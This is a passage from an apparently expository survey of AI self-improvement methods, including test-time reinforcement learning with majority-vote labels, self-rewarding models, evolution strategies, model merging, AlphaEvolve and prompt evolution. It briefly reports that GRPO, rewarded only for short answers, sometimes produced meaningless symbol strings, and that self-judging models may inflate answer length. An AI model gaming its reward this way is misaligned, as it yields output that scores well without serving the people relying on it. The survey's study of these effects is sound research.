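The average score can rise all the same. Take 100 problems, and suppose that on 60 of them the right answer starts with 50% and the leading wrong one with 30%, while the other 40 problems start with the shares in the table. The initial accuracy is 42%. It rises to 48% after one round and 52.8% after two, while the model is losing the right answers to 40 problems. After n rounds it is

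60% − 36%/(2ⁿ + 1)

The distance to 60% roughly halves each round, so accuracy levels off at 60%, the share of problems whose first majority answer was right. In this model, self-training only raises the accuracy of a single attempt to what a majority vote could already achieve.

TTRL runs have exceeded this limit. On AMC, the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote accuracy. The simple model treats every problem separately, but learning to finish an answer or set out a calculation on one problem can help on another and turn a wrong majority into a right one. Training still needs enough right majorities to teach those habits.

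Sampling more answers doesn't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong, since a larger vote only makes that answer more likely to win. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that, without outside information, a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one.

### When correct answers disappear

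Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the share of false majorities rose sharply with problem difficulty. Zuo's first AIME labels were wrong 63% of the time.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through TTRL in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Overall, they classed 44.5% as solvable both before and after training, 21.6% as degraded, and only 0.7% as newly learned. On MATH-500, the share of problems that degraded ranged from 0.8% for Qwen3-4B to 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B.

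Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the last third. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the right answer can still win, the *extinction window*. It lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and closed sooner on AIME. While a problem's label was changing frequently from one step to the next, the right answer appeared in 41.1% of Llama's samples, compared with 3.3% after the label had settled. A settled vote can therefore be a warning sign, and it can be detected without an answer key.

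The size of the damage is less certain because some of these figures conflict. Lin and colleagues report that Llama's accuracy on its degraded MATH-500 problems fell by 63 points on average. If 53.8% of the problems degraded this much, overall accuracy should have dropped by about 34 points, since the other large groups hardly changed. But their main results show a rise from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two measurements may come from different samples or settings. Shen and colleagues give better evidence of lost answers. After TTRL, Llama-3.1-8B solved 67.0% of its MATH-500 problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 91.6% after the same kind of training with true answers.

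Agreement can also grow where there is no accuracy to lose. On AIME 2025, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0% before TTRL and 0% after it.

### Repairing the labels

Liao and colleagues add a tool check to the vote. A verifier model turns each solution into a short Python program, an interpreter runs it, and a solution whose answer matches the output gets ω votes instead of one. Suppose 50 of 100 solutions share a wrong answer and 30 have the right one. If 5 of those 50 and 20 of those 30 pass the check, then with ω = 5 the wrong answer gets 45 + 25 = 70 votes and the right one gets 10 + 100 = 110.

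This raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. Qwen3-4B's AIME score rose from 36.4% to 40.0%. Five points on AIME is equivalent to one and a half problems, but the score rose for all five models in the study. The check is only partly external, because a model writes the program. If the solution and the program misread the question in the same way, a wrong answer will pass the check when the program is run.

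CoVerRL, a 2026 method from Pan and colleagues, trains a verifier together with the solver and uses its verdicts to filter the labels. Lin and colleagues compared it with ordinary TTRL and with their own method, TTRL-Guard. These are average accuracies on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3% | 36.3% | 19.3% |
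| TTRL | 24.1% | 42.3% | 57.6% |
| CoVerRL | 27.6% | 43.3% | 58.0% |
| TTRL-Guard | 29.2% | 45.5% | 59.7% |

The jointly trained verifier raised Llama's score by 3.5 points and the Qwen models' scores by a point or less. It learns to recognize correct solutions from the majority's labels, so it can pick up the majority's mistakes. TTRL-Guard, which has no verifier, shrinks the rewards while a label keeps changing, gives a small reward to other answers that win at least a quarter of the votes, and often skips updates on problems that were once disputed but now look settled. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards only answers with strong agreement and also trains the model away from unlikely ones.

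Shen and colleagues instead train the verifier on a limited set of questions with known correct answers, focusing on cases where the majority was wrong or a minority was right. They then freeze the verifier so it can't drift along with the solver. If the verifier rejects the leading answer, it checks the runner-up, and if it rejects both, the solver learns nothing from that question. On identical MATH-500 answers, this cut the number of wrongly rewarded answers by 73.1%, although it also withheld rewards from more correct ones.

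With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, Qwen3-1.7B scored 24.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.2% for TTRL and 24.7% for training on the true answers. But that verifier is more than twice the solver's size, so some of the ability may have come from the larger model. With a verifier of its own size, the solver scored 21.5%.

*TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model reword each test problem, then trains it on the original and the new versions. Some updates take a separate vote for each wording, while others pool answers from all the wordings into one vote. This could reveal when a majority answer depends on a misleading phrase. With TTVS, Qwen3-4B reached 90.3% on MATH-500 and 36.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 85.0% and 26.7% with TTRL. However, the model sees the majority answer when it rewords a problem, and the only filter on the new wording is its length, so a mistake can spread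 to every version.

### Models that mark their own work

Voting doesn't work for essays or advice because no two answers match. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had a model score its own responses. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on a few thousand human examples of answering requests and evaluating answers. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, then wrote new requests. The model being trained wrote four responses to each request and scored each response out of five.

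The best and worst responses formed a training pair for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. If w is the preferred response, l the other one, π the model in training and π₀ the model before this round, DPO minimises

−log σ(τ × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and τ is a positive constant. The loss falls as w becomes more likely relative to l than it was before. After each round, the updated model wrote and marked the next set of responses.

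Over two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test judged by another language model, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. The model also got slightly better at judging, as its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. But its responses more than doubled in length, from about 1,100 to 2,550 characters. Language models tend to favour long answers when judging. If the model and the test's judge share this preference, longer responses would raise both the training marks and the test score without being more useful.

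When the same model writes and scores the responses, any bias in its scores affects its training, and the updated model then scores the next set. Zhaoyang Wang and colleagues reported later in 2024 that gains in models with about 7 billion weights could fade after a few rounds, and suggested that accumulated bias in the scores was the cause. Their method, CREAM, compares the current model's rankings with those of the previous version and reduces the influence of pairs that the two versions rank differently. This detects unstable judgements but not a bias that both versions share.

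Tianhao Wu and colleagues added a third role, in which the model judges its own judgements and trains on the results. They also controlled for length when choosing pairs. Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 22.9% to 39.4% over four rounds, so longer answers can't account for all such gains. The win rate still measures another model's preferences. In Song's experiments on tasks with known answers, the benefit of self-filtering almost disappeared after two or three rounds.

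### Models that set their own problems

A fixed set of questions eventually stops teaching a model anything, because it either answers them all or has settled on its mistakes. Two systems from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, therefore train a *proposer* to write new problems for a *solver*. They differ mainly in where the correct answers come from:

| | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Type of problem | Small Python programs | Mathematics questions in words |
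| Check that the problem is valid | Python runs the program | The solver's answers agree to a moderate degree |
| Correct answer | Obtained by running the program | The solver's majority vote |
| Proposer's reward | Highest when the solver rarely succeeds, zero when it never does | Highest when half of the solver's answers agree |

In Absolute Zero, from Andrew Zhao and colleagues, one model plays both roles. It writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python can check all three. If the solver's average success rate on a problem is s, the proposer earns

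1 − s if s is above 0 and below 1, and 0 otherwise

If the solver attempts each problem eight times, the proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a problem solved once, 0.5 for one solved four times, and 0 for one solved every time or never. This directs the proposer towards problems at the edge of the solver's ability, which also give GRPO both successes and failures to compare.

The 7-billion-parameter coding version of Qwen2.5 rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, without any training problems written by people. The gain was larger in mathematics, which the model had not practised directly. Its reasoning skills may have transferred, but a base model with a low initial score can also gain a lot just by learning to work through a question and state its answer clearly. Code execution guarantees that each problem has a correct label, but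 it does not guarantee that the problem is worth learning from.

R-Zero, from Chengsong Huang and colleagues, starts with two copies of one model and trains them in turn. The solver answers each proposed question ten times. If p is the share of its answers that match the majority, the proposer's reward is

1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. A question with p = 0.5 earns 1, and one with p = 0.9 earns 0.2. The solver then trains on questions for which between three and seven of the ten answers agreed, with the majority answer as the label.

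This reward pushes the proposer towards questions whose labels are least reliable. The solver's votes can split because a question is usefully difficult, but also because it is ambiguous or because the solver strongly favours a wrong answer. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder questions to split its votes. The share of correct labels, estimated with a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

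The solver still improved over those three rounds. Qwen3-4B's average on mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 49.1%, with most of the gain in the first round. In longer runs, scores eventually fell, sooner for the smallest model than for the larger ones. Worsening labels are one likely cause, and repeated training on the model's own questions and answers may be another.

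## Populations of networks

R-Zero trains two copies of a model for different jobs. Other systems run many networks on the same job and use their scores to decide which weights to keep. Each candidate in these systems is a whole network, although the end product is usually a single network.

### Population-based training

Before training starts, engineers choose settings such as the *learning rate*, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Good values are hard to guess, and the best value may change during training. Engineers often train many networks with different settings and keep only the best one.

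*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which networks train in parallel and weak ones copy strong ones. Each network learns by ordinary gradient descent, and at intervals the system ranks it against the others. In one version, a network in the bottom 20% receives the weights and settings of a random network in the top 20%. The system then multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, chosen at random, and training continues.

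Suppose there are four members with one setting each, and the worst member copies the best:

| Member | Learning rate | Score | Change | Next score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0010 | 60 | None | 66 |
| B | 0.0005 | 45 | None | 50 |
| C | 0.0020 | 30 | Copies A, new rate 0.0008 | 71 |
| D | 0.0001 | 52 | None | 55 |

B is now the worst, so it copies C, and its new rate might be 0.00064. The copied weights were trained at 0.0010 and then 0.0008, and will continue at 0.00064. This process has produced a falling schedule that no engineer specified.

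In one of the original tests, 40 agents learned to play 15 three-dimensional game levels. The best agent averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% when the same number of agents trained with random settings and no copying. Copying only the weights or adapting only the settings gave smaller gains. Training with the final settings from the start also did worse, so changing the settings during training mattered.

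The method suits networks small enough to train by the dozen. With a large language model, each extra member of the population would require another very expensive training run. In 2023, Aleksei Petrenko and colleagues used the method to train simulated robot hands and arms, and software libraries such as Ray Tune offer it for general use. It can tune only settings that can change during training, which excludes the number of layers, according to *Population Based Training* in Sherpa's documentation.

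### Settings that pay too soon

Jaderberg and colleagues call their method greedy because it selects members by their current scores. Lowering the learning rate often raises the score at once, since smaller steps let the weights settle near a good solution, but it also slows later learning. Suppose one member has a high rate, scores 50 now and would finish at 90, while another has a low rate, scores 55 now and would finish at 70. If the system overwrites the first with the second, it loses the member that would have finished higher.

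Slow starters are more likely to survive in a larger population, because they can stay in the middle of the ranking. On Atari games, populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes worse results, while 20 to 40 members were enough for consistent gains. In 2021, Valentin Dalibard and Max Jaderberg proposed a version of population-based training that also considers how fast a member is improving.

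Selection can also favor a network that was only lucky. The game-playing agents' scores came from their last ten episodes, so under one version of the rule, a member copied another only if a statistical test showed that the other was better. Samuel guarded against the same kind of luck in his checkers program.

### AlphaStar's league

In a two-player game, a network's score depends on its opponents, so beating its own latest version may not be progress. Suppose an early attack beats rapid economic growth, a strong defence beats an early attack, and rapid growth beats a strong defence. A network that trains only against its latest version can learn to attack, then to defend, then to grow, and then to attack again. Each new version beats the one before it, but the network has returned to its first strategy.

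AlphaStar, which Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2019, plays the strategy game StarCraft II. To stop training from cycling through strategies that beat one another, they kept frozen copies of past networks as opponents. The system chose each copy with a probability proportional to (1 − x)², where x was the current network's chance of beating it. A copy that the network beat half the time was therefore chosen 25 times as often as one that it beat 90% of the time. The *main agents*, which were the intended product, played some games against these copies and some against current main agents.

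The league also contained *exploiters*. Main exploiters trained against the current main agents to find their weaknesses. League exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. An exploiter didn't have to play well in general. If it found one odd attack that worked, the main agents had to learn to defend against it. From time to time, Vinyals and colleagues reset exploiters to a network trained on human games so that they would search for new weaknesses.

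In the ablation tests, which removed parts of the league, main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540, compared with 1,824 for the full league. That gap corresponds to the higher-rated side winning about 84% of games. The exploiters also needed training, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

In another ablation, training only against current versions gave a rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 from training against a mixture of current and past versions. But the network trained without past opponents won only 46% of games against its most difficult past version, compared with 71% for the network trained on the mixture. An average rating can therefore hide the cycling problem. The finished system ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

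### Evolution strategies

Population-based training and AlphaStar both use gradients to improve each member. *Evolution strategies* (ES) improve a network using only the scores of randomly altered copies. In each round, the system makes N copies of the network, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores them on the task. It then moves the original weights towards the copies that did well:

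θ ← θ + α × (1/N) × (z₁ε₁ + z₂ε₂ + … + z_Nε_N)

Here θ stands for the weights, and εᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, one for each weight. Copy i has weights θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the amount of noise. The step size is α, and zᵢ is copy i's score, standardised as in GRPO.

For example, suppose a network with a single weight has four copies, with noise values of +1, −1, +0.5 and −0.5 and scores of 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The standardised scores are +1.26, −1.26, +0.63 and −0.63. Multiplying each copy's standardised score by its noise value gives four positive products with an average of 0.79, so the weight rises by 0.79α.

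This works because the average step points roughly along the gradient. For small amounts of noise, a copy's score R is approximately

R(θ + σε) ≈ R(θ) + σ(ε · ∇R)

If we multiply both sides by ε and average over many random draws, the first term disappears because the noise averages to zero. The second term becomes σ∇R because the noise values are independent and have a variance of 1. The system never has to calculate a gradient, so it needs much less memory. It can also regenerate the noise from the random seed instead of storing it.

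### Fine-tuning language models with ES

Researchers long assumed that ES could not cope with billions of weights. Earlier systems had used 10,000 or more copies to train networks with a few million. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned whole language models with only 30 copies per round. Their main test was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The table compares ES with the best of five reinforcement-learning variants for each model:

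| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement-learning settings separately for each model but used the same settings for every ES run. The baselines still varied greatly with the software, and two implementations of GRPO scored 13.9% and 27.8% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. ES had no clear lead on ordinary mathematics. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 53.0% to between 76.6% and 80.6%, while three published reinforcement-learning models scored between 78.0% and 80.6%.

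Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model only for giving short answers. With little or no penalty for drifting from the original model, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. ES did not, even though it had no such penalty. They suggest that under ES, a trick earns a high average score only if it still works after random changes to the weights. This was one task on one model, and it doesn't rule out tricks that survive those changes.

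Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*) did not reproduce ES's lead over GRPO on Countdown. They trained two small models on four tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 53.0% on Countdown with ES and 56.4% with GRPO, both far above Qiu's scores for the same model. The training setup therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice between the two methods.

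ES may have a different advantage. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, gave both methods the same amount of computation. They trained the first three models below on school mathematics and tested them on six varied tasks. The last model trained on harder mathematics, with four mathematics tests. Each cell gives the average percentage of problems solved with one attempt and within 32 attempts:

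| Model | Before training | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

GRPO always did better with one attempt, and ES with 32. ES avoided the loss of coverage that often follows reinforcement learning, but it added little coverage, and the 7-billion-parameter model became slightly worse at answering in one attempt. Better coverage also doesn't guarantee a better best result. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) reports that in a search for high-scoring programs, ES raised the average score but found worse top programs than plain repeated sampling.

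### Neural Thickets

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) offer an explanation for how 30 random changes could be enough to guide billions of weights: large pretrained models are surrounded by useful variants. They added noise to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and measured how often a single random change improved a model's score by a given margin. This happened more often in larger models.

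Gan and Isola scored 500 variants on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, chemistry and story writing. Most of the improved variants were specialists, and those that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others. Specialisation increased with model size.

RandOpt was built to test how much random weight changes alone could improve a model. It makes several thousand variants of the model, keeps the 50 that score highest on a training set, and takes a majority vote over their answers to each new question. This is best-of-N applied to weights instead of answers, except that it keeps 50 winners. With equal training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat ES and two reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and PPO, on models with up to 8 billion weights.

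That comparison leaves out the computation needed to answer each question. RandOpt runs 50 networks per question, whereas the main comparison gave the PPO and GRPO models one attempt. Voting over 50 answers raised each conventional method's score on Countdown to about 79% for a 7-billion-parameter model. RandOpt's best single variant also did much worse than the group of 50. Training one model on the group's answers recovers part of the benefit. On school mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B's score rose from 79.8% to 87.1% with the full group and to 84.3% with a single model trained this way.

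Many of the improvements are also rather shallow. In a test with strict rules about how to write the final answer, RandOpt gained about 31 points on school mathematics. About 19 of them came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and the other 12 from questions it had got wrong.

Measurements by Ba and colleagues support the idea that larger models need fewer variants. Cutting the population from 64 variants to 16 lowered the training score by 0.035 for a model with 0.5 billion weights, but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion. However, the larger model already scored about 0.90 out of 1, so there was less room for a difference.

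### Breeding new models from old ones

Evolution can also combine finished models. Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. They started with one Japanese model and two English mathematics models, all fine-tuned from the same base model, so that their weights still corresponded. In its simplest form, merging computes

merged weights = base + c₁(parent₁ − base) + c₂(parent₂ − base) + c₃(parent₃ − base)

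with different mixing numbers c for different layers. An evolution strategy searched for good mixing numbers, while the parents' weights stayed fixed. Akiba and colleagues also let evolution choose a path through the layers of different models, so that a text might pass through several layers of one model and then some of another.

The search scored its candidates on 1,069 translated school problems. These are the results on 250 other problems and on a general set of Japanese tests:

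| Model | Mathematics in Japanese | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Mathematics parent 1 | 18.4% | 60.1% |
| Mathematics parent 2 | 30.0% | 56.5% |
| Merged weights | 52.0% | 70.5% |
| Merged weights and evolved path | 55.2% | 66.2% |

The gain on unseen mathematics problems is too large to come only from overfitting to the problems used in the search. But an answer counted only if its reasoning was in Japanese, which lowered the scores of the English-language parents. Much of the merged model's advantage may therefore come from expressing in Japanese solutions that those parents could already work out. The general average also includes a mathematics test, so not all of its rise reflects better Japanese. Adding the evolved path raised the mathematics score by another 3.2 points but lowered the general score by 4.3, so a search on one kind of problem can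 reduce ability on others.

### One number per network

Training a population gets little information from each evaluation. Suppose 30 copies of a model each answer 200 questions. ES generates 6,000 answers and reduces them to 30 numbers, one for each copy. GRPO would use 6,000 separate rewards. It would also use *backpropagation*, the standard way to calculate gradients, to find how each weight affected the probability of every token. When a model learns from a written solution of 500 tokens, each token is a target. Backpropagation takes roughly twice as much computation as reading the text, but it gives a direction in which to change all the weights at once.

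If the score changed linearly with the weights, the share of an ES step's squared length that pointed along the gradient would be about

N / (N + d)

where d is the number of weights. With 30 copies and 7 billion weights, this is about four billionths. Nearly all of the step is then random movement in other directions. ES can still work if most of those directions hardly affect the task, which fits the finding that useful variants are common around large models. Merging avoids the problem by searching over a small set of mixing numbers instead of billions of weights.

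The random movement accumulates. In experiments by Ba and colleagues, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far from their starting values as GRPO did. Most of the individual changes were small, and resetting the smallest ones to zero had little effect on accuracy.

Researchers disagree about whether this drift damages other skills. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Under ES, the Countdown score levelled off after about 200 rounds, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. Ba and colleagues found no general loss on tasks outside the training data, and they blame the earlier result on overfitting to a small training set. Their explanation is plausible, since Abdi and colleagues used only 200 examples. But Ba and colleagues trained on different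 tasks and did not test the explanation directly by repeating the Countdown run with more data.

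## Evolutionary search over programs and prompts

In *evolutionary program search*, each candidate is a program. A language model makes new candidates by editing old ones, and an automatic scorer helps determine which of them become parents. Source code is easier to improve deliberately than a network's weights, which an evolution strategy changes almost blindly because nobody can tell what one weight among billions does. A language model can read a program, work out roughly why it is slow or wrong, and write a change that has a fair chance of helping. The model's weights usually stay fixed, so any improvement is in the stored programs.

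### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that runs the program and returns one or more scores. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system then repeats these steps, here for a program that trains an image classifier:

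1. The system draws a parent from its archive of past programs, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts the programs and their scores into a prompt. The parent classifies 86.2% of images correctly, and one of the others 79.6%.
3. The model replies with an edit, which lists the exact lines to find and the lines to put in their place. Here it increases the network from three blocks of layers to six and adds a penalty on large weights.
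4. The system applies the edit to the parent.
5. Evaluators run the new program and score it.
6. The archive stores the program with its scores, so that later cycles can use it as a parent.

AlphaEvolve runs many cycles at once. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, wrote most of the edits, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones. Scoring one program can take around 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve can test candidates in stages and run the compute-heavy tests only on those that pass the lighter ones.

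For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for solutions, rather than the solutions themselves. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best solution found so far. Programs selected early were good at making large gains from a random start, and later ones were good at fine-tuning.

### Keeping the archive varied

A search that always edits its highest-scoring program can get stuck, as Samuel's checkers program did, at a point where every small change makes the program worse. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, which guarded against this with *islands*, separate groups of programs that evolve independently. Each prompt contains two programs from one island, and the program that the model writes joins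 the same island. Every four hours, the system empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every test input. It picks group i with probability

P(i) = e^(s(i)/T) / (sum of e^(s(j)/T) over all groups j)

where s is a group's overall score and T is a temperature. If three groups score 12, 11 and 10, their chances at T = 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 the top group's chance rises to 87%. FunSearch lowers T as an island fills up and periodically resets it, so the search alternates between trying varied parents and concentrating on the best. Within a group, it favours shorter programs.

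*MAP-Elites* keeps variety by dividing programs into the cells of a grid according to features other than their score, and keeping only the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of these features. Suppose a 200-line program scores 0.9 and a 20-line program scores 0.7. An ordinary ranking might soon drop the short one, but the grid keeps both because they are in different cells. A new 22-line program that scores 0.75 would replace the 20-line one if they fell in the same cell, even though it scores well below the 200-line program. AlphaEvolve's archive combines ideas from MAP-Elites and islands.

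### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch evolved a single function inside a program that people had written. Its main test was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three positions in each direction, such that no three points lie on a line. Lines may wrap around the edges. The fixed part of the program added points one at a time, always taking the highest-priority point that didn't complete a line. The model wrote only the function that computed the priorities.

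In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before, but only four of 140 runs found it. The paper's results used on the order of a million samples from a fairly small model.

People contributed a good deal to another result, a lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with the dimension. The first search raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the winning program, they noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. They restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202, a gain more than four times as large as the first.

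FunSearch also evolved rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. On a simulated test with 100,000 items, its rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum. Best fit, a standard rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it, used 3.79% more. The evolved rules avoided leaving small gaps that later items were unlikely to fill.

Novikov and colleagues summarise how AlphaEvolve differs:

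| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Time to score a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerators |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Larger models | No benefit | Better results |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

Using several scores often improved results even when only one of them mattered. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs that excel on different measures tend to have different structures, which gives the model more varied examples to work from.

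### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

The standard way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that takes seven instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

It did this by evolving an optimisation program that searches for such methods. A program's score depended on the fewest multiplications it achieved and how often it reached that number from different random starts. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each method to the nearest whole or half number, so that the result had to be exact. The winning program came after 15 successive edits, which changed the optimiser, the starting values and the error measure, among other things.

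Faster methods for 4×4 matrices already existed, as Novikov and colleagues say in a footnote, but unlike the new method, they can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. Multiplying 1,024×1,024 matrices takes five levels of recursion, so the new method uses (48/49)⁵ as many multiplications as Strassen's, or about 10% fewer. It could easily be slower than Strassen's on matrices of ordinary numbers, though, because it uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of those takes at least three ordinary multiplications.

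Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved it on about 20%. Many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 spheres so that they all touch a central one, where the previous record was 592.

### A faster Gemini, and other results at Google

AlphaEvolve contributed most directly to self-improvement by speeding up the training of Gemini, the model that writes its edits. Much of the training time is spent multiplying large matrices, and the program that does this must split each matrix into blocks that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule for choosing the block sizes, using half of the matrix shapes that Google's engineers had collected. The other half served as a test. The new rule made the multiplication 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's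 total training time by 1%.

These two figures imply that the operation originally took only about 5% of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would shorten training by only about 5%. Further gains have to come from other parts of training, each with its own limit. The change also doesn't make Gemini better at writing edits unless Google uses the saved time for more training. The amount of human work saved is unclear because the white paper says AlphaEvolve replaced several months of engineering, while the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says weeks.

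AlphaEvolve found a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The formula keeps an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity from sitting idle.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported a longer list of results, all of them by its own account:

- A neural network for planning power flows in electricity grids found workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%.
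- The Spanner database wrote 20% less extra data for each storage request.
- The system took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a job that had previously taken people months.
- Google built an unusual circuit that AlphaEvolve proposed into its next generation of AI chips.
- The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models.

These results suggest that the method is useful in many kinds of engineering, but Google does not compare AlphaEvolve with a simpler search using the same models. The rise from 14% to 88% may also mean that the original network had a lot of room for improvement. In an earlier success in 2025, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, but Novikov and colleagues note that Google's ordinary design software independently found the same improvement.

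### Evolving prompts

The same loop works on prompts. *GEPA* (2025) describes a system that tries a prompt on a few tasks and records what happens, including the model's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. A model reads the record, explains what went wrong, and proposes a new prompt, which the system tests.

GEPA chooses candidates to build on from the *Pareto frontier*, the set of candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on every task. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves tasks 1 and 2, and prompt C solves only task 4. B is not on the frontier, because A solves everything B does and more. C is on the frontier even though it solves only one task, because A doesn't solve that task, and the next prompt may be able to combine the strengths of both.

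The GEPA paper compares its method with reinforcement learning by GRPO, which had 24,000 attempts at the tasks. GEPA learned much more per attempt and finished with a substantially higher score. It also beat MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimiser, by 12 percentage points on AIME 2025, or three to four of the 30 problems.

A failed attempt gives GRPO only a low reward. A model that reads the record of the attempt may find that a tool rejected a date because the day came first, and can add a line to the prompt to prevent the error. Reading the record should help most when a few sentences can state the missing information, and may help much less with skills that take practice, such as long calculations. The number of attempts also understates how much computing each method requires, because it leaves out the tokens that GEPA uses to diagnose failures and the computation that GRPO needs to update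 the weights.

### Simple methods for the same money

AlphaEvolve's results show that a language model and a good scorer can produce discoveries, but not that islands and grids are necessary. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI that rejects programs too similar to earlier ones and learns which language models give the best results.

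One simple method samples programs independently and keeps the best. The other, sequential conditioned sampling, generates programs in batches and prompts the model for each new batch with a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors. It uses scores only to choose the final program.

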